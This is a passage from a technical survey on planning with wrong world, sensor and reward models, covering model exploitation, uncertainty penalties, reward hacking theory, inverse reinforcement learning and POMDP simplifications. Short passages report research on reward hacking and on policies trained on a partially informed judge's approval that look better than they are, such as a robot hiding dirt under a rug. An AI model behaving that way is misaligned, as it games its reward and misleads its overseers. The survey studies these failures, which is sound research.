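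In the wall task, Tian and colleagues traced the error to the training data, where the agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The model therefore underestimated how far an action moves the agent, so the planner chose actions that were too large. Retraining on corrected positions raised the success rate from 39% to 82%. The original model had performed normally on its usual validation test despite the error.

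The predicted cost also couldn't be used to identify failing plans, since it was about as low for them as for successful ones. Restricting actions to the range in the training data raised success in the wall task to 52%, but lowered it in two other tasks. In one of those, only 3% of the planned actions had been outside the range before the restriction. The planner had combined ordinary actions into a sequence whose outcome the model predicted wrongly.

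*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) calls a failure a search error if another planner with the same model, cost function and computing budget would avoid it, and a model error otherwise. By this definition, many failures in the wall task are search errors, because a planner that stopped after 11 rounds would have avoided them. Yet correcting the model also removes most of them. Success rates therefore depend on the combination of planner and model, and changing the planner can reverse the ranking of two world models. *CriticJEPA* (2026) similarly reports better control after changing only how the agent generates and judges its plans.

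### Why a wrong model must misrank some policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a definition of model exploitation that doesn't depend on a particular planner. Given a set of policies and a reward function, two transition models M and M̂ are exploitable if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

V(π; M) > V(π′; M) and V(π′; M̂) > V(π; M̂).

In other words, M ranks π above π′ and M̂ ranks them the other way round.

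The paper defines this for transition models, but the same comparison works for an error in the sensor model. In the tiger problem, for example, the sensor's true accuracy might be 0.85 while the agent assumes 0.95.

| The agent opens a door at a lead of | Value in the true model | Value in the agent's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −73.6 | 33.6 |
| 2 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 3 | 16.3 | 26.7 |

The agent's model wrongly ranks a lead of one above a lead of three. The planning loss is still zero because a lead of two is best in both models. If the agent could choose only between one and three, it would open a door after a single report and lose about 90.

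The main theorem concerns policies that choose their actions at random. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are only slightly different. If neither model gives all the policies in the set the same value, and the two models do not rank them all alike, then the models rank at least one pair in opposite orders.

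The proof uses gradients. With finitely many states and actions, the value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so it changes smoothly. The gradient is the change in those probabilities that raises the value fastest. If the gradients of the two models point in different directions at some policy, then some small change raises the value in one model and lowers it in the other, so the policies before and after the change form a misranked pair. If the gradients point the same way wherever neither is zero, the models rank all the policies alike, which the theorem excludes.

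For example, suppose chance sends an agent to room A or room B, where it can press a button for a reward of 1. The true probability of room A is 2/3, but in the agent's model it is 1/3. If the agent presses the button with probability x in room A and y in room B, then, ignoring discounting, its value is (2x + y)/3 in reality and (x + 2y)/3 in the model. Raising x by 0.1 and lowering y by 0.1 adds 0.033 to the true value and subtracts 0.033 from the value in the model.

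The model can misrank policies even when the search considers only good ones. In the real environment, always pressing in A and pressing 90% of the time in B is better than always pressing in B and pressing 90% of the time in A, but the model ranks the second policy higher. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that such misranked pairs exist among policies within any fixed margin of the best one, and among nearly deterministic policies.

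The theorem does not show that the planner will choose the worse policy of such a pair. In the example, always pressing both buttons is best in both models, so a planner that finds the best policy loses nothing. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states and actions and an agent that sees the state. The paper leaves partially observable problems to later work, although the tiger example shows that misranked pairs can occur in them too. If the planner chooses from a finite list of policies, a wrong model may rank them all correctly, but the paper finds no general conditions that guarantee such a model exists, unlike the corresponding theory of reward hacking, which concerns errors in the reward function.

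### A horizon that rules out large disagreements

Since small mistakes in the ranking may not matter, the paper also defines exploitation with a tolerance ε. A pair of policies counts only if the first policy's value exceeds the second's by more than ε in one model, and the second's exceeds the first's by more than ε in the other. Adding these two inequalities shows that the value of at least one of the policies differs between the models by more than ε. The tight form of the simulation lemma limits this difference, so it also limits how strongly the two models can rank a pair in opposite orders.

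Let τ be the transition error between the two models, which earlier sections called ε, and let H be the effective horizon. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the tight bound on the difference in value can be written as

τH(H − 1) / (1 + τ(H − 1)).

Setting this equal to ε and solving for H gives the safe horizon:

H(ε, τ) = ½ [ 1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/τ) ].

With a transition error ε of 0.01 and a tolerance τ of 1, the safe horizon is ½(2 + √400) = 11 steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. Up to that horizon, the models cannot rank two plans in opposite orders with a gap of more than 1 in each model. The largest possible total reward over 11 steps is 11. With an error of 0.1 the safe horizon falls to 4 steps, and with an error of 0.001 it rises to 33. For small errors, the safe horizon is roughly √(τ/ε), so tripling it requires a model about nine times as accurate.

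The guarantee compares both models at the same discount factor. If later rewards matter more than the safe horizon allows, the agent can still lose reward by planning with the smaller discount factor, as the previous section describes.

A tolerance of ε also doesn't limit the planning loss to ε. Two policies may have equal values in the model, or the worse one may have a slightly higher value, while the true difference is large. In the earlier example of an agent that may leave a rewarding state for good, the two actions had equal values in the model, so neither was misranked. With a discount factor of 0.95 and an error of 0.01, the agent could still lose 5.5, although the formula guarantees a tolerance of 3.2. The general limit on the loss is 2ε, or 6.4 in this example.

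### Missed grasps and corrective data

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, trained a neural network to plan. The network repeatedly adjusts a plan using the value a world model predicts for it, and it learned to do this in imagination, with the world model held fixed. In one task, a robot arm that sees only images has to pick up a cube and move it to a goal. Sommer and Schilling inspected the failures and found that when a grasp missed the cube, one of their two world models, LeWorldModel, still predicted that the cube would attach to the arm.

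A more thorough search cannot correct this error, because the model predicts success for the missed grasp. Sommer and Schilling therefore corrected the model:

1. Run the trained planner in the environment and record the results, including its failures.
2. Train the world model further on these recordings.
3. Retrain the planner with the corrected model.

They ran two rounds and used validation results to choose which one to report.

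| World model | Success rate before and after | Rescaled score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 92.7%, 95.0% | 83.4%, 88.6% |
| PLDM | 85.3%, 93.3% | 66.6%, 84.8% |

The paper computes the rescaled score, which it labels "hard", from the same runs as the success rate. An arm that does nothing succeeds 56% of the time, so the score measures how much of the remaining 44 percentage points the planner gains.

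Retraining made the missed-grasp error much less common in LeWorldModel, but PLDM improved more, and Sommer and Schilling do not report this error for PLDM. Their results support retraining on the planner's own behaviour but don't show how much any single correction contributed. Comparing results before and after retraining also can't show whether the failures were more useful than the same amount of other new data. They say that retraining reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it.

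This defence requires the agent to act on its mistakes before it can correct them, which is acceptable with a simulated cube but not with a car on a public road. Qu and colleagues therefore first collect other drivers' failures in a simulator, using partly trained agents and scripted disturbances. An expert program labels every state these drivers reach with the action it would have taken and the value it expects. The planner then drives in simulation too, and the system updates its model on equal shares of old and new recordings. This avoids real crashes but requires an expert and an accurate simulator. In their tests, the agent also received an overhead view directly from the simulator, so the results don't show how well the method works with a real car's limited view.

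Another option is to add synthetic training data, because a world model trained on expert recordings seldom encounters the strange action sequences that a planner tries. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) did this in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. A planner that used the model's gradients to improve its actions then matched or beat the cross-entropy method in 10% of the time.

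### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

An agent that can't collect new data can try to avoid plans that its model predicts poorly. One standard approach works as follows:

1. Train several networks on the same data, each from a different random starting point.
2. For each imagined step, measure U(s, a), the amount by which their predictions disagree.
3. Replace the predicted reward r with r − λU(s, a), where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
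4. Plan, or train a policy, with the reduced rewards.

The networks in the group, called an ensemble, usually agree where data are plentiful and tend to differ where data are scarce, so the penalty counts against unfamiliar plans.

Penalizing plans for which the networks' predictions differ also discourages unfamiliar plans that are good. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* demonstrates this with a choice between two levers. The data contain only the first lever, which gives a reward half the time. The networks' predictions differ about ten times as much for the second lever, so an agent with a large enough penalty never tries it, no matter how much reward it would give.

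The paper's alternative treats the correct model as a hidden state. The agent trains on all the networks in the ensemble, without a penalty, and learns a policy with memory that does well on average. This policy tries the second lever and then keeps the better one. With 100 pulls, ten of them used for the trial, the agent earns 90 on average if the second lever pays 90% of the time, compared with 50 from the first lever alone. If the second lever pays only 10% of the time, the agent earns 46 on average. Trying the lever makes sense when a bad trial does little harm, but a penalty is safer when one mistake can be permanent. On 33 standard datasets, the method performed about as well as leading cautious methods, and it did best where the recorded behaviour was poor.

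An ensemble also can't detect an error that all its members share. In the wall task, every network learned from the same faulty position labels. When Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement among five networks, success rose from 39% to 61%, still well below the 82% achieved with corrected labels.

Partial observability adds another difficulty. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from images and train their policies on imagined runs generated by a learned model. The model keeps a compressed memory of past observations instead of a belief. In four simulated movement tasks, the researchers started 50-step imagined runs from familiar and unfamiliar situations, then carried out the same actions in the simulator.

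In imagined runs that started from unfamiliar situations, the ensemble's disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level seen in runs from familiar situations, while the predicted body positions moved further from the true positions. The imagined runs seemed to drift towards situations common in the training data, where all the networks agree, whether or not the real body would have ended up there. These situations often had high rewards, and the model systematically overestimated the rewards in its imagined runs, although its reward predictions were accurate when it received a real observation at every step. Berger and colleagues base the evidence for the drift on plots of the model's internal states and present it as an observation rather than a firm result. Still, low disagreement late in an imagined run is weak evidence that the run is realistic.

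A strong penalty can also look more successful than it is. In experiments with a simulated walking robot, *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) found that a stronger penalty narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated reward but lowered the imagined reward. The smaller gap means that the forecast error fell, but the planning loss may not have fallen.

### Short imagined runs from real states

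Since 2019, many agents have kept imagined runs short to limit how far a policy can move into situations where the model is wrong. The agent picks a state from its recordings, lets the policy act in the model for a few steps, and adds a learned estimate of the value of what follows. It then trains the policy on these short runs and repeats this from other recorded states.

Short runs limit compounding errors but make the agent rely more on the value estimate, which the policy can also exploit. After H imagined steps, that estimate has a weight of γᴴ, which for γ = 0.99 is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.13 after 200. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* found that without a penalty, short runs led to severe overestimates of value. Its agent usually imagined 64 to 512 steps and stopped a run when the ensemble's disagreement exceeded a threshold set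 from the data. The agent in these experiments saw the state directly. Berger and colleagues' results suggest that such a threshold may fail to stop a bad run in a model that learns from images.

### Checking the plan that wins

An agent can also check a plan after the search has chosen it. *Second Thoughts* (Tran and Yu, 2026) uses a world model whose predictions vary randomly, so a plan may score highest partly because its simulated runs were lucky. The agent therefore discards the search scores. It simulates the chosen plan four more times, does the same for the actions its ordinary policy would take, and compares the average returns. It follows the plan only if the plan's average is higher by more than twice the standard deviation of the policy's simulated returns.

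Tran and Yu used this check while collecting training data, then tested the learned policy without planning. The policy averaged 53% success on three robot tasks that require precision, compared with 32% when the agent followed every plan during training. In a separate test from 1,054 states in which the policy would have failed, planning led to success in 44 attempts with the check and 25 without it. From 746 states in which the policy would have succeeded, planning led to failure in 13 attempts with the check and 31 without it.

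New simulations remove the effect of luck in the old ones, but they come from the same model. If the model predicts that a missed grasp will pick up the cube, it will probably predict this again. Even among the tenth of plans with the largest advantage relative to that variation, only 42% did better than the ordinary policy in reality. The agent also has to finish the search before it can reject a plan.

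Tian and colleagues instead check whether the planned actions are consistent with the states the model predicts. They train a small network on recorded data to infer the actions that led from one state to the next. During the search, the planner applies this network to the predicted states and penalizes the plan if the inferred actions differ from the planned ones. The world models in their tests predict only one state for every five actions, and many different action sequences connect the same two states, so the network infers only the sum of the five actions.

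This check raised success in the wall task from 39% to 76% without correcting the model, and added at most 3.1% to planning time in the tasks where this was measured. When the agent replanned under the wall task's standard rules, which stop each search after ten rounds, the check raised success only from 88% to 89%. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, it raised success from 70% to 81% even when the agent replanned.

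The check brought no significant gain for planners that seldom lost a good plan during the search, and in one such case success fell from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues therefore suggest testing the planner on about 50 separate problems before using the check. They would carry out its current plan after every round of the search and count the problems that an earlier plan solves but a later one does not.

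## Errors in the reward model

In most of the examples so far, the agent has known its rewards but been wrong about the transitions or the sensor. The reward function R can also be wrong. A designer may misjudge how bad an outcome is, leave something out, or estimate R inaccurately from people's behavior and stated preferences.

### Why the horizon counts only once

Run the same policy in two models that differ only in their rewards. The runs can share every state, observation and action, so they never drift apart. If no reward is wrong by more than e, the discounted totals differ by at most e + γe + γ²e + …, which is e/(1 − γ). This limits the forecast error of every policy, and as before the planning loss is at most twice that:

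planning loss ≤ 2e/(1 − γ).

For e = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, the bound is 2 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.4, and an agent can lose this much. Suppose neither of two actions affects the state, their true rewards are 0.51 and 0.49, and the agent's model assigns 0.50 to both. An agent that always chooses the worse action loses 0.02 per step, for a discounted total of 0.4.

The simple bound for a transition error contains the square of the effective horizon because such an error can make the runs diverge. The table compares the bounds on planning loss for rewards between 0 and 1.

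| γ | Reward error of 0.01 | Transition error of 0.01 | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 198 | 100 |

The reward bound assumes the worst error at every step, but the exact effect depends on how often the policy collects the faulty reward. If F(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, the policy's value is the sum of F(s, a)R(s, a) over all states and actions. An error in R(s, a) therefore changes the predicted value by the error times F(s, a).

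In the tiger problem with an accuracy of 0.85, an agent that opens a door at a lead of one meets the tiger 1.46 times, after discounting, compared with 0.15 times for an agent that waits for a lead of two. If the model understates the penalty for meeting the tiger by 80 points, the forecast reward rises by 117 for a lead of one but by only 12 for a lead of two. The true penalty in the table below is 100.

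| Penalty in the agent's model | Opens at a lead of | Expects | Earns | Planning loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 43.3 | −73.6 | 93.0 |
| 50 | 2 | 27.1 | 19.4 | 0 |
| 100 | 2 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 0 |
| 150 | 3 | 15.3 | 16.3 | 3.1 |

A lead of two is best for any assumed penalty between 29 and 123, so even a large error may do no harm. Outside that range, understating the penalty is much worse than overstating it.

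### Wrong rewards and wrong beliefs

The agent's beliefs are correct in every row of that table, because the filter uses only T and O. But if an agent also treats its rewards as evidence about the state, the reward model becomes part of the observation model, and an error in it distorts the belief like any other sensor error. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be good or faulty, and the agent's model assumes that good machines pay out 80% of the time and faulty ones 20%. After three straight payouts, the agent is 98.5% sure that the machine is good. If faulty machines actually pay out 60% of the time, the correct figure is only 70.3%.

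An agent with a wrong belief also mispredicts its reward, even when its reward function is correct. The expected reward for action a under belief b is the sum of b(s)R(s, a) over all states. If two beliefs are a total variation distance d apart, their expected rewards differ by at most d times the range of the rewards. In the tiger problem, the overconfident agent's belief is off by 0.125 and the rewards have a range of 110 points. The product, 13.8 points, is the whole gap between the reward the agent expects from opening a door and what it gets on average, so better knowledge of the rewards can't remove it.

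### When a proxy reverses the ranking

Designers often use a proxy, a reward function that stands in for what they want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. The definition of model exploitation in the previous section has the same form, with transition models in place of reward functions.

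In one example, a robot chooses whether to clean the attic, the bedroom or the kitchen. The rewards are listed in that order.

| True rewards | Proxy | Reversed pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | none |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | attic alone; bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | none |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | attic and bedroom; kitchen alone |

The two safe proxies are safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can act at random, even the proxy in the first row can rank a worse policy above a better one. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 40% of the time scores 0.4 on the proxy but 1.4 on the true reward.

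Skalse and colleagues prove that a reversal is unavoidable on any set of policies that contains an open set, unless the two reward functions rank the policies the same way or one of them values all the policies equally. The same is true of model exploitation. For rewards, the reason is that value is linear in the visit counts F. Policies of equal value therefore lie on flat surfaces in the space of visit counts, and if the two reward functions' surfaces aren't parallel, some small step in that space raises one value and lowers the other.

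Their second theorem, which covers finite sets of policies, was more encouraging. It stated that if at least two policies in the set have different visit counts, every reward function has a proxy that reverses no pair of policies but neither gives the same ranking as the reward function nor values all the policies equally. In 2026, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* made what it calls a minor correction, excluding sets in which the visit counts of all the policies lie on one line, as they always do when there are only two policies. In such sets, a proxy can only keep the whole order, reverse it or make every policy equal. The corrected theorem shows that a safe proxy exists, but the designer's proxy may be a different one.

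Neither theorem measures how much harm a proxy causes. If a proxy is within 0.01 of the true reward everywhere and γ is 0.95, an agent that optimises it loses at most 0.4, however many pairs of policies the proxy ranks in the wrong order. If the proxy omits an important outcome, the error e is large and the bound allows a large loss. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, but that policy would count towards a reversal because its proxy reward is low and its true reward is high. Skalse and colleagues also cite experiments by other researchers in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a useful definition needs a threshold for the true reward, so that only a fall below it counts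 as hacking.

### Mistaking the world for the person's goals

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a person's reward function from their behaviour. The learner assumes that the person acts more or less optimally and looks for rewards that would explain the actions. This requires a model of the environment, and if that model is wrong, the learner can attribute behaviour to the person's goals when it was due to the environment.

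Suppose a person plays the tiger game with a listening accuracy of 0.70 and opens a door at a lead of four, which is optimal. An observer knows everything except the accuracy and the tiger's penalty, which is 100. An observer who assumes the correct accuracy would infer a penalty between 59 and 118. But if the observer assumes an accuracy of 0.85, waiting for a lead of four is optimal only for a penalty between about 560 and 2,700. The observer would then attribute the person's long listening to an extreme fear of the tiger rather than to poor hearing.

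If the observer plans with the same wrong accuracy, the two errors cancel and it also waits for a lead of four. But if someone corrects the accuracy and keeps an inferred penalty of, say, 1,000, the agent waits for a lead of seven and loses 3.9. Reusing an inferred reward with a better model or in a new environment is therefore risky.

The effect can go beyond a wrong magnitude. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a grid on which a person who tries to move right goes straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. In the numbers below, which fit this example, moves to the left have the opposite rewards to moves to the right, and moves straight up or down have no reward.

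| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Moving straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Moving diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Average for choosing "right" on the slippery grid | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for choosing "right" if nobody slips | 1 | −1 |

On the slippery grid, both rewards lead to the same behaviour. A learner that assumes nobody slips will conclude that the person likes moving straight right. If the person has reward B, that conclusion is the opposite of the truth, and a robot that relies on it to serve the person on a dry floor will go the wrong way.

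Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means they rank policies the same way, 1 means they rank them in the opposite order, and about 0.5 means the rankings are unrelated. They prove that if the assumed transitions differ from the true ones at all, the standard methods for inferring a person's reward function from their behavior can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one. An error in the assumed discount factor has the same effect, but a wrong assumption about how random the person's choices are does not change the inferred ranking. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already shown that the standard methods are not robust to wrong transitions, but it did not distinguish small errors in the inferred reward from large ones.

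The theorem describes the worst case over all reward functions, some of which are strange. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, but the learner's model gives the first state a probability of 0.51. The rewards for reaching the two states must be 50 and −50 to average 0 in reality and 1 in the model. A learner that considers such large, offsetting rewards implausible would avoid many of these mistakes. Skalse and Abate also suggest restricting the set of possible rewards, but warn that the set must still contain the true one.

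### When the person has a different model or a different view

The person whose goals an agent is trying to infer may have a wrong model of the world. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, treat apparently poor actions as nearly optimal under the person's own beliefs about how the world works, and estimate those beliefs from behaviour. In simulations and a study with 12 participants, this made estimates of people's intentions more accurate. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a learner that mistook a person's systematic bias for random noise sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. With a correct model of the bias, the learner could learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one.

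The learner may also lack information that the person had. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of doctors who choose treatment A for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, a standard method may infer that B is better and that the doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. Their method first fits one reward function to all the records. It then keeps that function fixed and looks for the smallest adjustments to individual patients' rewards that make the doctors' choices look optimal. Large adjustments suggest that the records omit something important, but the method can't identify what. It also relies on the doctors being competent, because a real mistake would look like missing information too.

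People who judge an agent may see less than the agent does, so a cleaning robot that pushes dirt under a rug can earn the same approval as one that removes it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) models such a judge as having a belief about what may have happened, based on what the judge observed. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove that under certain conditions, training on such judgements always produces policies that look better than they are, go to unnecessary lengths to impress the judge, or both. Even if the learner has an exact model of what the judge can see, the judgements may not be enough to determine the true reward.

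### Learning from preferences with an estimated POMDP

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, follow a model error through the filter and into an inferred reward. A person compares pairs of recorded runs, and the learner has the actions and observations but not the states. It proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate a POMDP and use it to compute a belief at every step of each run.
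2. Describe each step by a list of features, averaged over the belief, and add them up over the run.
3. Find the feature weights that best explain the person's choices.

The person is more likely to prefer runs with higher total reward, which they compute from the correct beliefs. The learner's beliefs are wrong, so it fits its reward model to the person's correct preferences using inaccurate descriptions of the runs.

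Their bound on the error in the weights has three parts. The statistical part shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The other two come from the belief error and from a term that stabilises the estimate, and both remain however many comparisons the person makes. Together they are proportional to the square root of the average belief error, so halving them requires reducing that error to about a quarter of its size.

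The guarantee requires (1 − δ(T))(4 − 3δ(O)) to be below 1, where δ is the overlap defined earlier. For a two-door sensor with an accuracy of 0.85, the transition overlap must exceed 0.68, compared with 0.41 under McDonald and Yüksel's condition for forgetting a wrong starting belief. Like the earlier guarantees based on overlap, it doesn't cover listening in the original tiger problem.

Zolnouri and Cayci tested the stages separately on synthetic problems. With 20 hidden states, the belief error rose at first and then levelled off, and it was roughly proportional to the error in the model. They tested model estimation on five models selected to meet their conditions. With 80,000 recorded runs, the typical estimation error fell to 42% of its starting value after 20 rounds. For reward learning, they added belief errors of a chosen size, between 0.05 and 0.30, instead of running a filter. The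 error in the weights fell as the number of comparisons rose from 10 to 50,000, and was generally larger when the beliefs were worse.

These results support the direction of the effects more than the size of the bound. At the smallest belief error in the reward experiment, the bound would be about 8 even with unlimited comparisons, but the limits on the weights and features keep the error below 4.5. No experiment used an estimated model in the filter and then inferred a reward from the resulting beliefs.

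### Paying an agent whose model is wrong

In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch*, Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026) study an employer who knows the true transitions and has to motivate an agent who doesn't. The payments depend on the current state and the next one. For each action the employer might want, they compute the cheapest payments that make that action the agent's best choice. The agent compares actions using its own model, while the employer calculates the average payment using the true one.

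For example, suppose that effort costs a worker 1 and succeeds 80% of the time, while idleness costs nothing and succeeds 20% of the time. The worker knows the 20% figure but may be wrong about the 80% figure. If the worker believes that effort raises the chance of success by d, a payment of b for success motivates effort when d times b is at least 1.

| Believed success rate with effort | Payment for success | True average payment | Worker's profit: expected, actual |
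|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 0.50, 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 0.33, 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.27, 0.07 |

The pessimistic worker would stay idle if offered the payment of 1.67 that suits a well-informed worker. The overconfident worker accepts a lower payment and earns less than expected.

When there are more possible outcomes, the employer can also promise payments for outcomes that the agent thinks are more likely than they are. Yılmaz and colleagues averaged the results of 20 random problems with five states, three actions and three steps. When the agent had a wrong model, it overestimated what it would earn. The employer promised more in total but paid less, and ended up better off than when both had the same model.

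This calculation requires the employer to know the agent's model. For cases where it doesn't, Yılmaz and colleagues propose starting with a finite list of candidate models and updating their probabilities from the agent's responses to successive contracts. This reverses the inference problem above, because the employer knows the agent's payments and costs and infers the agent's beliefs about the world from its actions.

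## Planning with a deliberately simplified model

Designers often put errors into an agent's model on purpose, because the correct model may be too hard to plan with.

Sztyglic and Indelman (2021), in *Online POMDP Planning via Simplification*, cite the result that solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that can be solved with memory polynomial in the problem's size. All known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. Solving a POMDP is hard partly because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state, and partly because there are so many possible futures. The tiger problem has three actions and two possible reports, so a planner faces six branches at every step and about 60 million after ten steps. With four actions and 64 possible sensor readings, a robot faces about 17 million after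 three steps.

A simplification doesn't have to change the agent's decision. Sztyglic and Indelman's planner represents each belief by a large sample of states, and its reward depends on how uncertain the belief is. Computing that uncertainty from the whole sample is slow, so the planner first uses part of the sample to find upper and lower bounds on each action's value. If one action is worth between 4 and 7 and another between 1 and 3.5, it can discard the second without computing either value exactly. If the ranges overlap, it uses more of the sample until they separate. In simulations this saved considerable time and led to the same choices as the full computation. The guarantee of making the same choice covers only the tree of possible futures that the planner receives, which is usually a sample too.

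Most simplifications offer less protection than this, and the harm they do depends on what they leave out.

### Assuming that the state will be revealed

A common simplification, called QMDP, assumes that the agent will see the state from the next step on. As Karkus, Hsu and Lee (2017), in *QMDP-Net*, describe it, the method has two stages:

1. Pretend that the state is visible, and compute the value of every action in every state: Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q(s′, a′), where the sum is over next states s′ and the maximum is over next actions a′.
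2. In the real problem, choose the action with the highest average value under the belief, Σ b(s)Q(s, a).

The first stage is as easy as planning with a visible state. The filter still uses the true observation rule, so the agent's beliefs are correct. The error is in the forecast, which is computed as if the agent will have a perfect sensor from the next step on.

In the tiger problem, an agent that could see the tiger would open the safe door at every step and earn 10 × 20 = 200. In the first stage, opening the safe door is worth 200, opening the tiger's door is worth −100 + 0.95 × 200 = 90, and listening is worth −1 + 190 = 189. If the agent believes that a door is safe with probability q, the QMDP value of opening it is 90 + 110q. The QMDP value of listening is 189 regardless of the belief or the accuracy of the reports.

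QMDP therefore assigns no value to the information gained by listening. The agent listens only because this is a low-penalty way to wait for the tiger's location to be revealed, and it opens a door when q exceeds 0.9. With a true accuracy of 0.85, it opens at a lead of two. This happens to be the best policy, so the planning loss is zero even though the agent expects 189 and receives 19.4. With an accuracy of 0.70, it opens at a lead of three instead of four, and the planning loss is 5.1.

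If the agent can also do nothing for a reward of 0, QMDP values that option at 190, one point more than listening. The agent then does nothing at every step because it expects to learn which door is safe without listening, so it earns 0 when it could have earned 19.4. Unlike the earlier agent, which did nothing because of its small discount factor, this one gives the reward behind the safe door its full weight.

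QMDP works better when the agent gains information from actions it would take anyway, as when a robot sees new walls while it moves. In Karkus and colleagues' simulations, QMDP succeeded in at least 97% of runs in simple grid worlds and in a grasping task. It succeeded in only 37.3% of runs in Hallway2, a navigation problem designed to expose its failure to seek information.

### An oracle that reports a region

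Zhang and Liu propose a milder assumption in *A Model Approximation Scheme for Planning in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*. The agent plans as if an oracle told it only which region of states contains the true one. Smaller regions make planning easier but the model less accurate. The method reduces to QMDP if every region is a single state, while the problem is the original POMDP if one region contains every state, because the oracle then reveals nothing.

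In the experiments, each region contains states that are close together. A region of radius 1 consists of a state and the states that each action is most likely to lead to from it. At every step, the oracle chooses a region that contains the true state and covers as much as possible of what the agent would consider likely without its help, so that it reveals little. After planning, the agent acts in the real environment without the oracle.

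Zhang and Liu tested this on a simulated robot in two office buildings, with 280 and 200 states. No exact method of the time could solve problems this large. The robot knew where it started and received a reward of 0.99ⁿ for correctly declaring, after n steps, that it had reached its goal. With low noise, it moved forward correctly 88% of the time and recognised a wall 90% of the time. With high noise, both figures were 70%. The rewards in the table are averages over 1,000 runs.

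| Building, noise | Radius | Time to solve | Reward with the oracle | Reward without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, low | 0 | 1.3 seconds | 0.828 | 0.807 |
| A, low | 1 | 56 minutes | 0.819 | 0.816 |
| B, low | 0 | 0.6 seconds | 0.883 | 0.866 |
| B, low | 1 | 41 minutes | 0.876 | 0.869 |
| A, high | 0 | 1.4 seconds | 0.813 | 0.597 |
| A, high | 1 | 100 minutes | 0.722 | 0.635 |
| B, high | 0 | 0.7 seconds | 0.872 | 0.446 |
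| B, high | 1 | 66 minutes | 0.818 | 0.565 |

With low noise, the robot nearly always knew roughly where it was, so the oracle added little and even QMDP was close to the best policy. With high noise, larger regions raised the reward considerably, but the computer could not solve the problem for a radius of 2. In building B, the robot quickly got near its goal but then often couldn't tell the right room from similar ones nearby.

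The last two columns also bound the planning loss. An agent can always ignore the oracle, so the best reward with its help is at least as high as the best reward without it. In building B with high noise, the best possible policy must therefore earn between 0.565 and 0.818, apart from sampling error. Few other wrong models provide such a bound, because the model must never undervalue the best policy. But the bound can be very loose. In the tiger problem, the QMDP forecast is 170 points too high even though the loss is zero.

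### A cheaper sensor model

A robot with a camera may use a large neural network as its observation rule, which gives the probability of an image in each state. A planner has to evaluate the network for thousands of imagined images before every action. Lev-Yehudi, Barenboim and Indelman (2023), in *Simplifying Complex Observation Models in Continuous POMDP Planning with Probabilistic Guarantees*, study a planner that uses an observation model that is faster to compute for the imagined images. The agent still updates its belief on real images with the original network, so the simplification causes errors only in its forecasts.

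Let Δ(s) be the total variation distance between the two observation models in state s, on the scale from 0 to 2. Let Vᵢ be the largest total reward, positive or negative, that the agent could still collect from step i on. For any policy, the two models' forecasts then differ by at most

Σᵢ Vᵢ · E[Δ(sᵢ)],

where the sum is over the future steps of the plan, and E is the average over the states that the policy reaches at step i in the cheap model. This follows from the argument about drifting runs: the runs part at step i with probability at most Δ(sᵢ)/2, and the remaining rewards can then differ by at most 2Vᵢ.

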